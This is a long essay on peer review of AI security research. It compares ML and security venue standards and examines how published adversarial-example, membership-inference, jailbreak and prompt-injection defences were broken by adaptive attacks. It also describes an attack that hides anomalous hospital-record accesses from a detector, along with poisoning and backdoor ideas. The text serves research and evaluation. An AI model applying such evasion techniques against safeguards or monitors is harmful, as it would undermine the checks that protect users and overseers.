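Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they agreed that cruder attacks were more likely than invisible ones and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

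They also found a defence that testing a single model would not reveal. Attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system, so a system could protect itself by refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones. The team, which included Microsoft, was reporting on its own systems, and outsiders can't check the account, but the defence papers had no evidence of this kind.

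Mangal and colleagues defended the standard rules in 2023, but accepted that the practical impact of the research was unclear, that companies deployed vulnerable models anyway and that few used certified defences. They also repeated the criticism that the usual attacker is too weak, because it can make only small changes, and too strong, because it has exact control over every pixel.

Their main reply was that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes can't be secure against that attacker. This argument holds for someone who can upload an image file, but it is weaker for the vandal at the stop sign, who can't set the value of each pixel in the car's camera. Robustness to small changes is also not enough to make a model secure, as the MNIST experiment showed.

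Mangal and colleagues also argued that nobody can write down a formula for whether two images mean the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues had seen the same difficulty, and suggested testing defences on types of change not seen in training, such as new backgrounds or distortions, and accepting a rougher measure of a more realistic threat. Mangal and colleagues preferred the precise measure, partly because a proof ends the cycle in which one team publishes a defence and another breaks it, though only for attackers who stay within the budget.

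Another part of their defence is about the quality of models and has little to do with attackers. They connected robustness with "conceptual soundness", meaning that a model relies on features a person would consider appropriate. One of their examples is a model that recognises dogs by the tennis balls in photographs and so mistakes a cat with a ball for a dog. This argument is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had recommended to researchers whose work had no realistic attacker.

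The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A paper on small changes can be good machine learning and can rule out one type of attack. It needs further evidence to show that a real system is safer, and a security reviewer is more likely to ask for that evidence.

### Averages and worst cases

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper in a section of his own. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them. A single calculation using the gradient will produce an error in most undefended models, even if such errors are so rare among all possible images that random testing would almost never find them.

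Goodfellow wanted researchers to choose a model according to how often they expected an attack. If *q* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, the expected error is

(1 − *q*) × error on ordinary inputs + *q* × error under attack.

In his example, one defence was better than no defence only if attackers of the specified type supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Below that, its extra mistakes on ordinary images outweighed the benefit. The formula shows this trade-off, but it assumes that attacks arrive at a fixed rate. Attackers respond to what they find, and a weakness they can exploit may attract more of them. Evtimov and colleagues similarly objected that benchmarks assume an attacker whose abilities never change.

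Robust accuracy combines worst-case and average measurement, because it is based on the worst change to each image but averaged over all the images. That may be acceptable for a photo-sorting app. In privacy research, where each record may belong to a different person, the average can hide the result that matters most.

Membership inference is a simple example. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 records from a model's training data and 1,000 others. It identifies 20 of the training records with no mistakes and guesses on the remaining 1,980. About 990 of those guesses will be right, for a total of 1,010 out of 2,000. The attack's accuracy is 50.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

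A second attack could reach the same accuracy by being very slightly better than chance on every record.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Identifies 20 training records, guesses on the rest | Flags 505 training records and 495 others |
| Correct answers | 1,010 of 2,000 | 1,010 of 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| People it exposes with confidence | 20 | None |

If the training data came from a clinic, attack A has revealed 20 patients. Attack B has produced a list of 1,000 names, nearly half of them wrong, so the attacker can't tell which people on it are patients. Attack B would do worse in a town of 100,000 people where 1,000 attend the clinic, because it would flag about 49,000 people who had never been to the clinic.

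The attacks also differ in their true-positive rate, the share of training records that an attack flags, and their false-positive rate, the share of other records that it flags by mistake. When attack A flags only the records it identifies with high confidence, its true-positive rate is 2% and its false-positive rate is zero. Random guessing with the same true-positive rate would have a false-positive rate of 2%.

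In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and other researchers argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because an average does not show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. This is how a security researcher looks at the problem, since a lock that fails for 20 customers in 1,000 is a bad lock even if it works for the rest.

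The verdict on a defence can depend on the measure used. A method reported to reduce an attack's accuracy to 50.5% may appear to have solved the problem, especially to a reviewer used to judging models by accuracy. The general criteria at ML venues would allow a reviewer to object that this figure doesn't support a claim to protect everyone in the data, but they don't prompt reviewers to consider this.

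The stricter measure needs more data. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 outsiders, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would mean nearly 300 false identifications among the 99,000 people in the town who have never attended the clinic. Authors who claim a very low rate therefore have to test their attack on many thousands of records from outside the training data.

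## Why can one paper fail at both, and how often does it happen?

A paper can fail at both kinds of venue if ML reviewers find its method too familiar and security reviewers doubt that anyone would carry out its attack. Fixing one problem leaves the authors less time and fewer pages to fix the other. There is no known count of how often this happens to AI security papers. Related figures suggest that an average paper submitted to one security venue and one ML venue would probably be rejected by both anyway, so two rejections are weak evidence of a gap between the fields.

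### An invented example

The following paper and its results are fictional. It studies data poisoning, an attack that tampers with the examples a model learns from, in an online marketplace. The marketplace uses a model to hide fraudulent listings and regularly retrains it on reports from buyers. The paper shows that a dishonest seller could use false reports to make the model hide a rival's honest listings. The researchers took the attack algorithm from an earlier ML paper, adapted it to an attacker with only an ordinary buyer's access, and estimated what the attack would cost. They can't experiment on real sellers, so they test the attack on their own copy of the model.

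Anyone who runs a marketplace would want to know about this, but reviewers could object to almost every part of the paper.

| Part of the paper | Likely objection at an ML venue | Likely objection at a security venue |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | It isn't new | Earlier poisoning attacks already made this result predictable |
| Target | One product reveals little about machine learning in general | The copy may lack protections that the real filter has |
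| Experiments | There are no standard benchmarks or comparisons with rival attacks | Nobody has checked whether the marketplace's staff would notice the false reports |
| Explanation | There is no theory of when the attack works | Designers of other systems can't tell whether they are at risk |

These objections are inferred from the criteria that the conferences publish, and real reviewers might raise different ones. All of them are reasonable.

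Suppose an ML venue rejects the paper and the authors revise it to meet the reviewers' objections. They prove a theorem about how much false data it takes to change a model's answer. For the proof, they assume a simpler model than the marketplace's and an attacker who knows all the other training data. They also run the attack on standard image datasets and compare it with several other attacks. To make room, they move the cost estimate and most of the marketplace description into an appendix.

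The paper is now better by ML standards. But if the authors send this version to a security venue, reviewers there will read about an attacker who knows the whole training set, which no seller does, and about image collections that no seller has a reason to poison. ACM CCS asks for experiments that match the threat model, and most of the experiments in this version no longer do.

If the authors start at a security venue, they have the opposite problem. To answer its reviewers, they persuade the marketplace to let them test the deployed filter under supervision. They find out how often the marketplace's staff catch false reports and replace their guesses about cost with real prices. This takes months, and the results depend on one company's procedures and confidential data. An ML reviewer can't reproduce them and may see only careful engineering for a single product, even in NeurIPS's "use-inspired"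 category.

The authors can avoid some of this. They could keep two versions of the paper, with both the theorem and the marketplace study in the longer security version. A test on a second company's filter would address both the ML complaint about a single product and CCS's question about generality. Revising for the same reviewers is also safer than guessing what new ones will want. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that 87.3% of papers sent back for major revision at NDSS 2025 were eventually accepted. The conflict is worst for authors who revise for one community, get rejected again and send the same version to the other because its deadline is close.

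### Reviewers who know half the paper

Giving the paper to reviewers from both fields can make things worse. Suppose one reviewer is an expert on data poisoning, another on online fraud, and the third on neither. The poisoning expert recognises the algorithm and sees nothing new in it. The hard part was adapting it to someone with a buyer's limited access, but this reviewer doesn't know enough about marketplaces to appreciate that. The fraud expert can think of several ways that staff might catch the false reports, but can't tell whether adapting the algorithm was difficult. The third reviewer gives a middling score with low confidence.

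Both reviews could be accurate. Each expert is sure about the half of the paper that looks ordinary to them and has to take the other half on trust.

In *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies*, an interview study of soil microbial ecologists, one interviewee described the same problem in grant applications, comparing interdisciplinary work to building a bridge between two mountains. The bridge starts a little below each peak, on ground the builders know, so the proposal will "never look cutting-edge" to a reviewer on either side. This is one person's experience in a distant field, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to soil.

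The paper also needs someone to argue for it when the reviewers confer. Andreas Zeller, a professor of software engineering, served in 2021 on the program committees of CCS, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and the conference on Programming Language Design and Implementation (PLDI). Zeller (2021) explained in *Reviewing across fields ICSE PLDI CCS* that a paper at ICSE or PLDI generally needs at least one reviewer to champion it. He was at first the only supporter of one PLDI paper, which three other reviewers opposed, but the committee accepted it after a long discussion.

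A reviewer who understands half of a paper is less likely to fight for it like that, because they would have to defend the other half against someone who knows it better. Papers may not get much discussion at CCS either. The discussions Zeller saw there were short, and he had the impression that many reviewers would go along with any majority if it meant they could finish.

NDSS 2025 had 3,629 reviews for 1,311 papers, or about 2.8 per paper. With so few reviewers, a badly matched one may take the place of the only person who could have argued for the paper.

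### Similar conflicts in neighbouring fields

Zeller could compare standards directly because he reviewed for all three conferences. The papers he read for CCS were about finding software bugs, and all claimed to find more than earlier tools. None discussed statistical significance, whether the results would generalise, or the study's limitations, and none shared its data. In his view, they could have failed immediately at a conference on software engineering or programming languages.

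Even so, he gave his CCS papers higher scores than average. If a paper described its method well and gave a good argument for why it should work, he could judge the method for himself and tolerate a weak evaluation. His account shows that the same person may be more forgiving at one venue than another, and that a paper can satisfy security reviewers on its results yet lack most of what a neighbouring field expects. He noticed that some of the CCS papers reinvented techniques already known in software engineering, and urged their authors to look for related work outside their own community.

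Zeller warned that he had seen only a small fraction of each conference's papers and reviews. His security papers were about testing software, and he didn't compare CCS with an ML venue.

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer architecture and security researcher, described how a single reviewer can make conflicting demands. In a post for Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the professional group SIGARCH, he invented "Rev. B", an exaggerated reviewer of papers on defences. Rev. B wants a defence to respond to attacks that are already known or popular, but also to stop the strongest possible attacker. Rev. B would therefore fault a defence against today's common attacks for not stopping the strongest attacker, and would fault a defence against an unpublished attack because that attack isn't yet known or popular.

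Rev. B also wants a security proof that a computer can check, and rejects any defence that produces false alarms as useless in the real world. Sethumadhavan replied that such proofs often rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and that banks and email providers rely on fraud detectors and spam filters that make mistakes. He also thought a cheap defence could be worthwhile even if it stopped only weak attackers. Hardware designers have a further reason to prepare for attacks that don't exist yet, because a prototype chip can take years to make.

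The invented marketplace paper faces a similar choice between a proof and a realistic setting. But Rev. B isn't evidence of how often reviewers behave like this. Sethumadhavan, who had served on nearly twenty committees in the two fields, said that no reviewer fully matches Rev. B, but that reviewers occasionally show some of these traits.

### Two standards, or one of two?

Suppose a paper has a 0.4 probability of meeting the ML standard and a 0.4 probability of meeting the security standard, and that the two are independent. The possible outcomes are:

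| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both standards | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Meets exactly one | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Meets neither | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |

A mixed panel that required both standards would accept only 16% of such papers. Authors who can try one community and then the other need to satisfy only one of them, and have a 64% chance of doing so. Having two possible audiences therefore helps, as long as preparing the paper for one doesn't hurt its chances with the other. If the authors write for both audiences at once, and the compromise lowers the chance of acceptance at each venue from 40% to 25%, the probability of failing at both rises from 36% to 56%.

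The two standards are unlikely to be fully independent. Clear writing and careful experiments help anywhere, so a paper that does well in one field should have a better chance in the other. If each standard is met with probability *p*, then

P(meets neither) = (1 − *p*)² + *ρ* *p*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes, equal to 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With *p* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability of failing at both is 48%, and the probability of meeting both standards is 28%. More papers fail at both in this case because the two communities agree more often about which papers are bad.

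Real acceptance rates are lower than 0.4. NDSS accepted 16.1% of its valid submissions in 2025. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, put ICLR's rate that year at 32.2%. If a paper had average chances at both, and the decisions were independent, the probability of two rejections would be 0.839 × 0.678, or about 57%. Any positive correlation between the decisions would raise it. To show that AI security papers have a special problem, someone would have to find that they fail at both more often than comparable papers on other subjects.

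### How much is chance?

In 2021, NeurIPS tested how far two committees from the same community agree by having them independently review the same 882 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The first figure below follows from the other three by subtraction.

| Result | Papers |
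|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| One accepted and the other rejected | 203 |
| Both rejected | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper | 118 |

The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process with new reviewers. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee, counting withdrawn papers as rejections, or 18% excluding them.

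The decisions were still far from random. If each committee had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. They actually disagreed on roughly two-thirds as many.

Two ML committees both rejected 462 of the 764 papers that stayed in the process, or 60%, with no difference between fields to explain it. They split on another 203, so a split decision doesn't require a difference between fields either. If NeurIPS rejects an AI security paper and USENIX Security then accepts it, that could be because only security reviewers understood it, but a second NeurIPS committee might have accepted it too.

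NeurIPS ran an earlier version of the experiment in 2014, and it also implied that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review were repeated. Seven years later, the organisers checked what had happened to the papers. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citation counts among the accepted papers, but they did among the rejected papers that the organisers could trace to other venues. The organisers concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

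These experiments covered a single ML venue and papers on every subject. A security committee and an ML committee would probably disagree with each other more than two NeurIPS committees do, since they have different criteria as well as different members, but the NeurIPS results don't measure how much more. Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggest that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary. If the same is true of security venues, chance may matter more at a conference like NDSS, which accepts a smaller share of submissions than NeurIPS.

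### AI security at NDSS

NDSS 2025 provides limited direct evidence about AI security. The committee accepted 211 of the 1,311 valid submissions. The security of ML, AI and large language models was the most common category among both the accepted and the rejected papers.

NDSS doesn't exclude AI security, since it accepted more papers in that category than in any other. But a subject can have both the most acceptances and the most rejections because many people submit papers on it. For example, a conference might receive 300 papers on AI security and 30 on power grids. If it accepts 15% of the AI security papers and 30% of the power grid papers, it accepts 45 and 9, and rejects 255 and 21. With the rates swapped, AI security still leads in both, with 90 acceptances and 210 rejections.

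Acceptance rates are more useful. The highest were for papers on large-scale critical infrastructure, followed by trustworthy computing. The rate for AI security was lower, but it is unclear whether it was above or below the conference's average of 16.1%. In a commentary for NDSS (2025), Pöpper, one of the program chairs, took the lower rate as a sign of strong competition and perhaps uneven quality, which she thought might be common in fashionable subjects. That is plausible, but stricter reviewers or doubts about whether the papers belonged at a security conference could also explain it.

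Small groups often top acceptance-rate rankings by chance. In the NDSS figures for countries, Belgium, Liechtenstein and Taiwan tie for the highest acceptance rate, at twice the overall rate. Belgium had three of nine submissions accepted, and the other two each had one of three. A small research topic could top a ranking of topics for the same reason.

Even an unusually low acceptance rate for AI security wouldn't show a penalty for crossing fields. The category could include conventional security papers about AI products as well as papers that depend on new results in machine learning, and a penalty would mainly affect the second kind. A popular subject might also attract more weak papers. The chairs desk-rejected another 58 submissions, which aren't counted in the 1,311. Any papers rejected as out of scope would be among those 58, so the acceptance rate could miss the clearest cases of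 poor fit.

### How interdisciplinary work fares elsewhere

The best evidence of a disadvantage comes from research grants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to a major Australian funding scheme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give the percentage of the project that belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score each proposal from 0 to 1. Scores were higher when a project was divided more evenly between fields and when those fields were further apart. A project shared by biologists and artists would score higher than one shared by biochemists and geneticists.

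The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded. On the fitted curve, the success rate falls from about 20% for a project in a single field to about 15% at the maximum interdisciplinarity score. This pattern held in nearly all research fields and remained after adjusting for the applicant's main field, the type of institution and the number of collaborators.

The study couldn't identify the cause. Reviewers may have lacked the knowledge to judge every part of an interdisciplinary proposal, but these proposals may also have been less focused, or weaker on average. AI security would probably score low on the study's measure of interdisciplinarity, because machine learning and computer security are both branches of computing, so the effect on an AI security proposal would probably be small.

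*Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council also had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of its two main schemes. The article calls this an objective measure of bias, but the gap could also come from differences in the quality of the applications.

The evidence on papers is more mixed. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) compares 122 working papers that scientists eventually published with 115 that were still unpublished. The published ones were slightly more interdisciplinary, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The study attributes the lower output of interdisciplinary scientists mainly to the work before submission, such as planning and coordinating the research. But the working papers came from only 63 of the 854 scientists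 in the sample, and some of the published ones may first have been rejected by several journals, which the comparison can't show.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy studied papers before publication in *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*. They distinguished papers whose topic crosses fields from papers that draw on knowledge from several fields. They expected that the first kind might suffer because it cuts across the standards of different disciplines, while the second might benefit. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study: Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* that they found an interdisciplinary knowledge base was associated with publication success, but an interdisciplinary topic was not.

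If the same distinction applies to AI security, authors might do better to frame a paper around one community's question and use the other's knowledge to answer it. The marketplace paper could be about fraud, with machine learning as one of its tools, or about learning from unreliable data, with a marketplace as the test case. But the evidence comes from journals in physics and related sciences, so this is only a suggestion.

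Software engineering researchers have described difficulties much like those of the invented authors. In *Not real or too soft?*, Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 of them about publishing work that draws on other disciplines. Respondents reported problems with both the topics of their papers and the way reviewers handled them. More experienced researchers were less likely to change direction because of the feedback. The survey can't show how common these problems are, because most respondents worked on subjects such as human-computer interaction, psychology and education, and people with a bad experience to report may have been more willing to take part.

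### What outsiders can't see

ICLR's reviews are public, so outsiders can study how it treats different subjects. Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026 by topic. The average acceptance rate was 30.4%, with a range from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for those on radiance fields, a method of building three-dimensional scenes from images.

Xu and colleagues also compared papers with nearly the same average score. In 2026, at a score of about 5, the typical difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. Some differences were much larger, but they warn that picking out the largest exaggerates them. When they tested all the topics together, a paper's topic helped predict the decision even after they accounted for its score and the year. The evidence was fairly modest for such a large dataset, with *p*-values between about 0.005 and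 0.03 depending on the method.

None of this proves that ICLR treats some subjects unfairly. Area chairs read the reviews as well as the scores, and may know that reviewers in one area are stricter than those in another. Xu and colleagues give an example from their own field, attacks against AI systems. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. A more effective backdoor may be easier to detect, and a single overall score doesn't show how a reviewer weighed effectiveness against detectability. Xu and colleagues want researchers in each area to write down what they consider essential.

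How reviewers are matched to papers may also matter. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the organisers deliberately matched reviewers to the kind of contribution a paper made. An earlier disadvantage for unusual kinds of contribution did not persist.

Outsiders can't repeat this analysis for security venues, because the reviews and rejected papers are private. The statistics from NDSS show that it rejects many AI security papers, but not how many it rejects for an old algorithm, an unrealistic attacker or poor experiments. They also don't show whether a paper's reviewers came from security, machine learning or both, or whether anyone argued for the paper.

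Outsiders also cannot reliably follow a paper from one community to the other. If ICLR rejects a paper that later appears at USENIX Security, a researcher can compare the two versions and read the original reviews. If USENIX rejected the paper first, the public record begins with the ICLR submission, and only the authors and the USENIX committee know about the earlier rejection. If ICLR rejects a paper and it is never published, outsiders cannot tell whether a security venue also rejected it or never received it.

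## Why are attacks published more often than defences?

In 2023, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security accepted 21 papers presenting evasion attacks on models and four presenting defences against them. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who report this count in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers are too lenient with attacks and too suspicious of defences. Reviewers have some reason for suspicion, because specialists who re-examined published defences broke most of them.

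### The burden of proof

Attack papers and defence papers make different kinds of claim. Take the small image changes described earlier, where *x* is an image, *F* is the model and ε is the attacker's budget. The attacker claims that

*F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*) for at least one image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The defender claims that the model *F* gives the same output for an image *x* and every slightly altered version *x*′, so that *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*). A reviewer could confirm the attacker's claim by running the model on one altered image, but nobody can test the defender's claim on every altered version. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker can move each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, each has 17 possible settings, so the image has 17³⁰⁷² possible versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A certified defence offers a proof instead, but most defences rely on tests.

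In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described an asymmetry between attackers, who need only one method that works, and defenders, who must show that no method does. Eykholt and colleagues accept this reasoning but think reviewers expect defences to withstand too many kinds of attack. They say reviewers let the attacker study the model without limit and ignore other parts of the system that might hinder the attack.

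Some researchers describe a cycle that discourages work on defences. Because so many defences have failed, reviewers suspect that a new one hasn't been tested enough, even when they can't point to a flaw. The authors have little time to run more tests before the decision, so the paper is likely to be rejected. Even if it is accepted, a team of experts may break the defence later, which makes reviewers more suspicious of the next one.

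### What the count leaves out

The figures of 21 and four don't show that reviewers are biased, because Eykholt and colleagues don't report how many papers of each kind the conferences received. If authors submitted about five attack papers for every defence, reviewers with identical standards for both would have produced much the same result. Eykholt and colleagues also don't list the papers they counted, so readers can't check how they classified a paper that contained both an attack and a defence.

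Carlini (2020) pointed out in the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that researchers who break their own defence usually have nothing to publish. The most careful researchers may therefore abandon a defence before any reviewer sees it, which is a reason to expect fewer submissions of defences.

Researchers may also prefer to submit defences to ML venues. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists twelve relevant papers accepted at ICLR 2018, three times as many as the two security venues accepted in 2023, although one of the twelve only proposed detecting adversarial examples. Carlini estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS received between 50 and 100 defence submissions. Neither source counted attack papers at those conferences, so the imbalance may be much smaller there.

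### Two rejections at ICLR

Eykholt and colleagues support their argument with two defences that ICLR rejected in 2020. One used methods for reconstructing a signal from incomplete data to recover an image that an attacker had altered. One reviewer they quote called this defence "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that made attacks harder to design without making the model more robust. Eykholt and colleagues object to rejecting a defence on such grounds when nobody has a clear attack in mind.

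The other paper was about adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples until it labels them correctly. A reviewer told the authors to follow the community's guidelines and test the defence with an adaptive attack. They replied that they already had and asked how to design a stronger attack, but nobody answered.

Other conferences published both defences. The first appeared as Dhaliwal and Hambrook's *Compressive Recovery Defense* at a conference on neural networks in 2020. The second appeared as *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) at a conference on AI and statistics. Publication doesn't show that either defence works, and Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether they do.

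The reviewer's doubts about the first defence had some basis. Dhaliwal and Hambrook had extended a defence that NeurIPS accepted in 2018. In a review published by NeurIPS, one of that earlier paper's reviewers called it a good contribution but added that they "would not be surprised if an attack is developed". In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues developed an attack on it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

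Their attack doesn't prove that the extended version fails too. But the two reviewers had similar doubts about closely related defences, and one still thought the paper worth publishing. Temperament may partly determine how much a reviewer is bothered by the possibility of an attack that nobody has found yet.

### An attack on hospital records

As an example of leniency, Eykholt and colleagues examine *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, which USENIX Security accepted in 2023. The attack is on a model that looks for hospital staff opening patient records they have no reason to see. A doctor or nurse first opens other records, chosen so that the request for the target record no longer stands out. These extra requests must also look innocent.

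The attacker has full knowledge of the model and knows all or part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a doctor would have either. The hospital's IT department would presumably run the detector, and a doctor who asked to experiment with it would attract attention. Someone in the IT department could get access more easily, but might also be able to bypass the detector.

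They also estimate how much of the log a doctor could see. A week's log in the study averaged 82,498 requests, so an attacker who knew 30% of it would know about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 and have to work out the rest. The figure of 140 is probably too low, since one patient may account for several requests and doctors can also observe their colleagues. But ten times as many would still be less than 6% of the 24,700.

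In the paper's own tests, partial knowledge of the log reduced the attack's success from 77% to 70% for the target record and from 100% to 25% for the covering requests. The attacker could still often reach the target record unnoticed, but would probably leave a trail of suspicious requests. These results assume that what the attacker knows about the log is accurate.

The criticism of this paper is persuasive, but critics chose this one paper to illustrate their argument and call it representative without having sampled others. Its reviewers may also have accepted it because it showed a weakness in the detector that a hospital would want to know about before someone finds an easier way to exploit it.

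### How defences lost reviewers' trust

*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defence papers accepted at ICLR in 2018, leaving out those that offered proofs or claimed to stop only black-box attacks. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the original papers' threat models. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

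Some of the attacks were simple. Several defences cleaned each image before the model saw it, in a way that gave an attacker no usable gradient. The attackers ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, this gradient was accurate enough to guide an attack.

Authors began testing their defences more thoroughly after 2017. Tramèr and colleagues report that hardly any defences were tested that year against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defence. About a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and got past all of them with existing techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Many authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting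 it to their own.

Defences for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce material its developer has tried to block). Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The papers that proposed these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing only a fixed list of known attacks.

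These studies don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that illustrated different ideas, and Nasr and colleagues wanted a wide range of techniques. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers. Still, others can check much of it. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. All the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

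Carlini agrees with part of the complaint about reviewers. In his experience, they expected a defence to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and turned down good papers with more modest aims. He thought a paper that claimed that much was almost certainly wrong, so by his account reviewers were accepting some defences that were less believable than some they rejected.

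He would let authors set realistic limits on the attacker, but not choose the attack. For example, authors could claim that a defence works against someone who can query the model only 100 times a day. They would then have to consider everything that person might do within that limit, including attacks that nobody has published.

### What an adaptive evaluation has to show

If *A* is the set of all attacks that a threat model allows, and *T* is the set that the authors tried, then

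lowest accuracy under any attack in *A* ≤ lowest accuracy under any attack in *T*.

Suppose researchers test their defence with five attacks and the model's accuracy never falls below 52%. This shows only that its robust accuracy is at most 52%, since a sixth attack could reduce it to 3%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", which is informative only if those running the test tried hard to break it.

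Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code for reasons it might fail, and looked for the one or two components on which it depended. They then designed a loss function, a score that measures how close the attack is to fooling the model. Many of the original tests had used a score that could improve without bringing the attack any closer to success, so even an attack that achieved the best possible score might have failed. When an attack failed, they worked out why and revised it. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

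A reviewer can rarely repeat this work. Carlini says he and his three co-authors spent two months on the thirteen defences. Even if all four worked on nothing else, that is less than three weeks of one expert's time per defence. This is quick for a research project but far longer than anyone spends on a review. A reviewer who finds no flaw in an evaluation therefore can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was badly designed.

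Reviewers can still look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives five:

| Result in the paper | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many | The longer attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well |
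| The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on changes | Someone who can replace the whole image should always succeed |
| A much larger budget hardly helps the attacker | More freedom should lead to more errors |
| Random changes cause errors that the gradient-based attack misses | The gradient is probably leading the attack astray |

A reviewer who spots one of these can make a specific objection that the authors can answer, unlike the vague suspicion that Eykholt and colleagues describe. But a paper can pass all five checks and still be wrong, and authors may not report the results a reviewer would need. Authors' assurances are not much help either. Carlini found that defences that hid the gradient often came with a long explanation of why they did not hide it.

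### Why language models make this harder

Reviewers of image defences could at least judge them against a fixed attack budget and an agreed measure of success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models has lost both. ICML published the paper as a position paper in 2026.

Someone attacking a language model can usually write anything, so there is no fixed limit on the attacker under which to compare defences. Researchers who study whether a model's safeguards survive further training let the attacker change the model as well. It is also less clear what counts as a successful attack. Anyone can see that a model has called a cat a dog, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment and sometimes expertise. A reviewer may not know, for example, whether a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon would work.

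Researchers often use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded, and this can distort the results in either direction. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, which makes attacks look stronger. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. A defence can also score well by refusing every request, so researchers have to show that the defended model is still useful. That is hard to measure when people use it for so many different tasks.

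Automated attacks are also less reliable here. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced. On a subset of those tests, the best automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence that withstands all the standard software may therefore still fall to a patient, imaginative person, and few authors can recruit 500 people to test their defence before a deadline.

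Even a careful test may be impossible to repeat. Companies update their models without saying so, and a weakness that researchers report in May might be gone when reviewers check in July. Reviewers then can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has fixed the problem.

Like Gilmer and colleagues, Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether they are studying a real weakness or trying to understand attacks in general, and they ask reviewers to judge each paper accordingly. A paper about a real weakness could be valuable without a precise definition of harm, but one that aims for general understanding should choose a smaller problem that researchers can define and measure. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the field looks less orderly because it has finally started to work on real security problems.

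### Defending the system around the model

Eykholt and colleagues would broaden the definition of a defence to include measures in the system around a model. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely used software toolbox either alter the model or filter its inputs. Evtimov and colleagues had already found that the surrounding system can shut out an attacker who needs several attempts. Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker's queries tend to be nearly identical, so they are easy to notice.

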